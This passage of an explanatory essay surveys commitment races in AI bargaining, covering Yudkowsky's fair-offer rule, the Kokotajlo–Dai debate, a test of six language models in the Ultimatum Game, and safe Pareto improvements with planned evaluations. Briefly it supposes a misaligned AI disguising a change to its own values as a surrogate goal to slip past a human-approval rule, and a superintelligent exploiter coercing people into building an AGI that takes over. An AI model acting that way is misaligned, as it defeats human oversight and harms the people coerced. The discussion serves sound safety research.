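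Agents might also refuse a scheme that would protect both of them. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Friendly suggests they use the descending lists of bargains from Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, and doesn't much mind a fight. It also expects Friendly to ask for more once the procedure has made a fight less dangerous, so it opts out. Friendly could promise not to ask for more, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have asked for without the procedure. DiGiovanni suspects Clippy is wrong to be so confident, but thinks this needs a separate argument.

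Soto and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in the comments on Soto's 2024 post about updatelessness. Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn things, since learning something cannot hurt such an agent unless somebody deliberately punishes it for knowing. Soto agreed, and said the difficulty is deciding which of your actions should depend on what you learn. A driver in Chicken can safely learn that the other car has no steering wheel, but still needs a policy on whether to swerve in response. According to Soto, no rule settles this independently of an agent's starting beliefs, so updateless agents with different starting beliefs may adopt conflicting policies.

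Greater intelligence may not remove the difficulty. Soto observes that as a machine improves at Go, it beats humans more easily but has just as much trouble beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share. Soto doesn't think disaster is likely, and thinks most deliberation will very probably be safe in practice because of the particular values and rules of thumb agents will have. This is a more modest reason for optimism than Yudkowsky's, since it depends on what the agents happen to be like.

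### Harm without exploitation

Kokotajlo proposed in the thread that an AI might have a built-in constraint against being exploited. Another commenter doubted that this could work robustly, because some exploiters will already have committed without waiting to see how others respond. Kokotajlo replied that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, so nobody can exploit a rock, or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. Others may still do terrible things to that agent for no gain and make it very unhappy, but he wouldn't count this as exploitation.

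The commenter accepted the distinction but noted that it makes the protection true almost by definition. Agents who carry out unprofitable threats need not be stupid, since they may be keeping a commitment that looked worthwhile when they made it. Kokotajlo agreed that if there are enough such agents, resisting exploitation might not be worthwhile for an agent that cares only about consequences.

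An agent who knows that you follow Yudkowsky's rule, and whose payoffs you have judged correctly, cannot gain by demanding too much from you, however early it commits. The more agents of this kind a demander expects to meet, the less it gains by committing to an unfair demand. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that bullies in such a population would mostly get into damaging fights. But Yudkowsky went too far in saying that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots, because two agents can each make a reasonable commitment given their beliefs and still end up in conflict. The rule limits the losses from a dispute when both sides follow it, but one side's following it does not ensure that the other will.

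Derek Parfit described an extreme case decades earlier, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines people who cannot deceive one another and who never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. Such people can benefit from becoming "threat-fulfillers", who always carry out their threats, and others can defend themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who never give in to threats. Parfit's narrator shares a desert island with a threat-fulfiller who enslaves him by threatening him with a bomb. The narrator ends his slavery by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, which makes threatening him pointless.

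Then the other man forgets that the narrator ignores threats. He threatens to blow up the island unless the narrator hands over a coconut, the narrator ignores him, and they both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. An updateless agent would reject that distinction and judge the refusal by the policy it belongs to. But the policy worked by making threats pointless, so it could not deter a man who had forgotten about it.

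The fair-offer rule would have been far less dangerous than ignoring every threat. Suppose the man with the bomb values the coconut at 1 and his own death at −1,000. The narrator could hand over the coconut about 99.9 per cent of the time, and the man would still gain nothing on average from the threat. The narrator would then have about a one in a thousand chance of dying.

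## Whether AI systems would follow such a rule

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky's comment and replied that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle commitment races gracefully. He said Yudkowsky's reasoning was not consequentialist in the narrow sense Kokotajlo had used. But he was not confident that the AGIs people end up building will reason that way. In *The Commitment Races problem*, he warned that even an AGI with the right values might get into so many fights with other value systems that we would wish we had built one that only wanted paperclips.

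He saw several ways this could go wrong. Experts asked today for an account of rationality will offer causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause, evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they would be evidence for, or the game theorist's advice to best-respond. An AGI built on any of these would be a narrow consequentialist. An AGI might also pick up such ideas from its surroundings in an early, foolish stage, as people do. Narrow consequentialism might also serve it well for a long time, since it works when no other agents are around and often when they are. By the time the AGI could rewrite itself to reason better, it might already be thinking about commitment races and be caught in one.

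According to a critic's summary in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Yudkowsky thinks the superintelligences people might really create will very likely avoid commitment races, whether or not every conceivable mind would.

### How six language models played

Language models learn from human writing, including a lot of game theory, so their behavior is early evidence of the ideas an AI might pick up. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the Ultimatum Game for sums between $10 and $10,000. Each model played either for itself or as an adviser to a person, against either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. A model playing the responder had to name the lowest share it would accept.

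| Model | Lowest share accepted (average) | Share offered as proposer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 62.3% |

GPT-5 mini behaved almost exactly like the rational responder in textbooks, who accepts anything above zero, so a proposer who knew this could keep more than 99 per cent. When it proposed, it justified its low offers with the same textbook argument. Mistral came close to refusing anything below half. The experiment could not have detected the fair-offer rule, because each model had to give a single threshold and could not answer that it would accept $4 out of $10 five times in six.

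Some models accepted a smaller share as the sum grew. The line Araujo and Uhlig fitted to DeepSeek's answers falls from about 24 per cent at $10 to about 4 per cent at $10,000, and Gemma's falls from about 20 per cent to 3. These declines fit Kokotajlo's expectation that high stakes weaken resistance to bullying, though the larger Llama moved slightly the other way. The smaller Llama required at least half in most settings but accepted much less when it played for itself against another AI, so it did not apply one fair point everywhere.

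As proposers, the models often explained generous offers as a way to avoid rejection, and some gave away well over half. A responder who commits to refusing everything below $9 could easily exploit a proposer like this. But no responder in the experiment made such a commitment, and five of the six models were small enough to run on a notebook computer. Araujo and Uhlig therefore give good evidence that training on human text doesn't reliably produce a responder who is hard to exploit, but only weak evidence about far more capable systems.

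### Is there a general rule to follow?

Kokotajlo worried about whether AIs would do the sensible thing. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory, or that it would look the way Yudkowsky expected. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck at the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one.

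In the Ultimatum Game, the rules already specify the demand, the sum and the payoffs if the demand is refused, and Yudkowsky supplies the fair point himself. A decision theory would have to work all of this out from a description of an arbitrary situation, including whether anyone is making a demand at all. Dai also thought it plausible that no such theory exists, and that the best anyone can do is race as cleverly as possible or use some messy mix of racing and cooperation.

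Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He agreed that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution must have, which ruled out some proposals he considered naive, but had not claimed to know how to derive the solution from first principles.

The fair-offer rule is therefore best seen as a test for proposed theories. A theory fails if an agent following it would give $9 to whoever commits first. Nobody can yet give an AI a theory that passes and expect the AI to behave well in general.

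### Kokotajlo's remedies

Kokotajlo went further than Dai in thinking that any simple algorithm of the kind decision theorists study might do worse than most humans when many different agents learn about each other, make commitments and rewrite themselves over a long period. He hoped he was wrong, but suggested looking at other kinds of algorithm. He imagined taking a wise and virtuous person, removing their remaining faults, and putting them in a secure simulated environment with powerful tools. This person could consult the standard decision theories and ignore them when their recommendations were bad.

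A more concrete proposal was the constraint against being exploited. The AI would have a classifier that judges whether a situation counts as exploitation, and it would reject any action that set the classifier off. An exploiter might find a case that the classifier misses, and an oversensitive classifier might block good deals. Kokotajlo did not think this was necessarily a hard problem. He argued that an opponent that can search a detailed simulation of the AI for loopholes will probably beat it anyway, and that the classifier could treat any offer found through such a search as exploitation. He acknowledged that this defence works only if the AI knows about the simulation. The classifier also needs some standard of fairness, so two AIs with different classifiers could disagree about what is fair, as they could if one used the Nash solution and the other used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

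He also suggested that an AI could ease the conflict between learning more and committing early by putting off much of its thinking about what hostile agents might do, while still learning about the world and about bargaining in general. Kokotajlo thought that things might mostly work out if the agents in a race were wise enough to do this before they stumbled on too much information about each other.

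*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted on 12 April 2025, built a much stronger claim on the same idea. It argued that a superintelligence faces only two deadlines, neither of them urgent. It must commit before it simulates other agents and reads their commitments, and before its own deliberations become too long for others to simulate. By the next day, the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, because an agent might imagine an opponent accurately by accident. On 16 April the author withdrew the key step because of the possible exception for those who commit in ignorance, but still thought that the scheme for splitting the pie could stop a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster. The same difficulty limits Kokotajlo's remedy, since delay gives an AI time to think but doesn't settle which commitment it should make.

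History might help with that. In some cultures, people could swear binding oaths and lost status if they broke them. Many cultures also developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding exploiters. An AI could study how well these ideas worked, including when people from different cultures met.

### Reasons for optimism, and human weakness

Kokotajlo called the situation messy but "not necessarily grim". Once an agent understands commitment races, it has a reason to stop being a narrow consequentialist. He also expected that realistic agents would not start out as narrow consequentialists unless specifically built that way. They would probably have learned or evolved some defences against exploitation. He expected a society of AGIs to be at least as good at cooperating as dath ilan.

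Dai found this far too optimistic. Humans are "kind of terrible at this", he wrote. They give in to empty threats of hell, the heroes of popular films give in to threats, and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. AGIs that learn from humans, or defer to them on such questions, may be no better. They may even be worse, because future threats will be unlike anything human intuitions evolved to handle.

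Knowing the theory may not be enough either. Another commenter had seen several groups of people lock themselves into punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles, even though they were trying to apply ideas from this field.

Kokotajlo answered that humans are bad at this, but society mostly functions. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. AGIs with only human skill would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and end up with norms and a stable government.

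Dai replied that the comparison understates what a superintelligent exploiter could do. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work and cannot make them so miserable that they rebel. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AGI that shares its goals, and then let that AGI take over. This seems to be the stronger argument, since a government can suppress kidnappers only if it is more powerful than they are. Kokotajlo accepted that such differences exist and wanted to study them. He also said that if AGI does lead to terrible conflict, there is a good chance, possibly more than half, that the cause will be AGIs that defer to humans. He gave another large share of the probability to humans building naive consequentialists, knowingly or not.

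Neither Kokotajlo nor Yudkowsky appears to have publicly revised these views in 2025 or 2026. Most of the newer work comes from researchers who are trying to make failed bargaining less destructive, rather than to find the right bargaining rule.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could agree to drop their demands if the two turn out to be incompatible, but each may fear that the other would exploit this by asking for more. Yudkowsky's rule is a policy for answering a demand, but here neither AI can answer unless it bound its successor to a suitable policy beforehand.

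A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The general method is for agents to make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

The AIs could do this by simulating the conflict. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a war would destroy 40 of it, and each AI has an even chance of winning what remains. Each commits to make the same demand as before and to honour the result of a simulated war if talks fail, provided the other has made the same commitment. Both demand 60 and the talks fail. They run the simulation and the winner takes all 100, so each expects 50 instead of the 30 expected from a real war.

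An SPI can make a fight less destructive without preventing it. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands 50 per cent of the say, while B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each adds a clause to its program. If talks fail and the other program has a similar clause, the program proposes that both agents attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because these proposals match, the agents still fight over their incompatible demands but don't destroy everything.

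Surrogate goals can reduce the harm done when threats are carried out. Suppose bandits often hold up a caravan, which hands over its goods four times in five and otherwise resists and gets shot at. The caravan commits to treating toy guns exactly like real ones. If toy guns are slightly cheaper to fire, the bandits will switch to them. They still get the goods four times in five, but when the caravan resists, they fire foam darts. An AI could similarly design its successor to care about a new outcome that doesn't matter to the AI's original goal, and to give in equally often to threats against either. If the new threats take slightly fewer resources to carry out, the other side will prefer them, and failed negotiations won't damage the original goal.

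None of this requires the agents to agree on what is fair. A can go on believing that half is fair while B insists on 80 per cent, and both still gain from leaving out the doomsday device. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each agent reports what it demands and what it will do if bargaining fails. The model's safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) change what happens after a failure but leave the demands alone. They therefore avoid the greater risk of conflict that comes with higher demands and the exploitability that comes with lower ones. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a computer scientist, said in a March 2026 talk that the parties don't even have to agree on what would have happened without the SPI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) explains that players may not know how a game would normally go, or may hide what they believe in order to bargain better. An SPI avoids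 this problem by improving the payoffs while keeping the game strategically the same.

### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI makes everyone better off if the original demands stay the same, but it can tempt people to change them. In the war example, suppose an AI could settle for an even split, worth 50, or demand 60. Let *p* be the chance that the other side gives in. With a real war as the alternative, the demand is worth 60*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which beats 50 only when *p* is above two thirds. With a simulated war, it is worth 60*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which beats 50 whenever *p* is above zero.

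An AI that foresees this may refuse to take part, as Clippy did. DiGiovanni therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused the SPI. Some researchers also want the agent's demands to match those it would have made if it had known of the refusal in advance. An AI would meet the first condition but not the second if it demanded 60 per cent whether or not the other side took part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the other side would stay out.

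An agent might also hesitate because its willingness to join could encourage opponents to stay out and bargain harder, or because the parties might insist on incompatible SPIs. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which agents avoid these problems and all prefer the same SPI. That SPI leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely, so two AIs that each demanded 60 would get at least 40 each. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea, because an agent that accepts only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than giving in doesn't reward that side for holding out. The simulated war above fails this test because each AI gets 50 on average by holding out, more than the 40 it would get by giving in.

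The 2024 result assumes that agents choose their commitments independently, which isn't true in a commitment race because agents commit early to influence others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument survives without this assumption, but it still needs checking. The result also requires agents to believe that opponents who stay out won't bargain harder for that reason, and to be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that such transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

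Surrogate goals may avoid the need to verify what a program would have done, because the other side might only have to check that the successor has the new goal. But once the bandits use toy guns, the caravan has a reason to resist more often, since foam darts are harmless. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns, and if each side expects the other to adapt, the two sides are back in a commitment race. A successor that truly cares about the surrogate goal has less reason to increase its resistance, because it would mind losing what the other side threatens. That is an argument for adopting the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand.

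### Tests of current models

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but isn't overwhelmingly confident, because AIs or their developers might rule out SPIs by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The exception would have to be narrow, because a misaligned AI might try to pass off some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

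The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such commitments, and whether they propose an SPI when one is clearly advisable. It will also check whether models understand SPIs once the concept is explained, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, and look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment. The tests will start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The Center will then test whether simple measures help, such as adding material about SPIs to the prompt.

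DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow for testing how models handle safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous failure. The tests look for clear mistakes and don't measure how hard a model bargains in general, so they will not show whether it follows anything like Yudkowsky's rule. DiGiovanni also grants that clear mistakes may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center has posted a brief report on its first tests and is building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs, but it has very few people to do the work.
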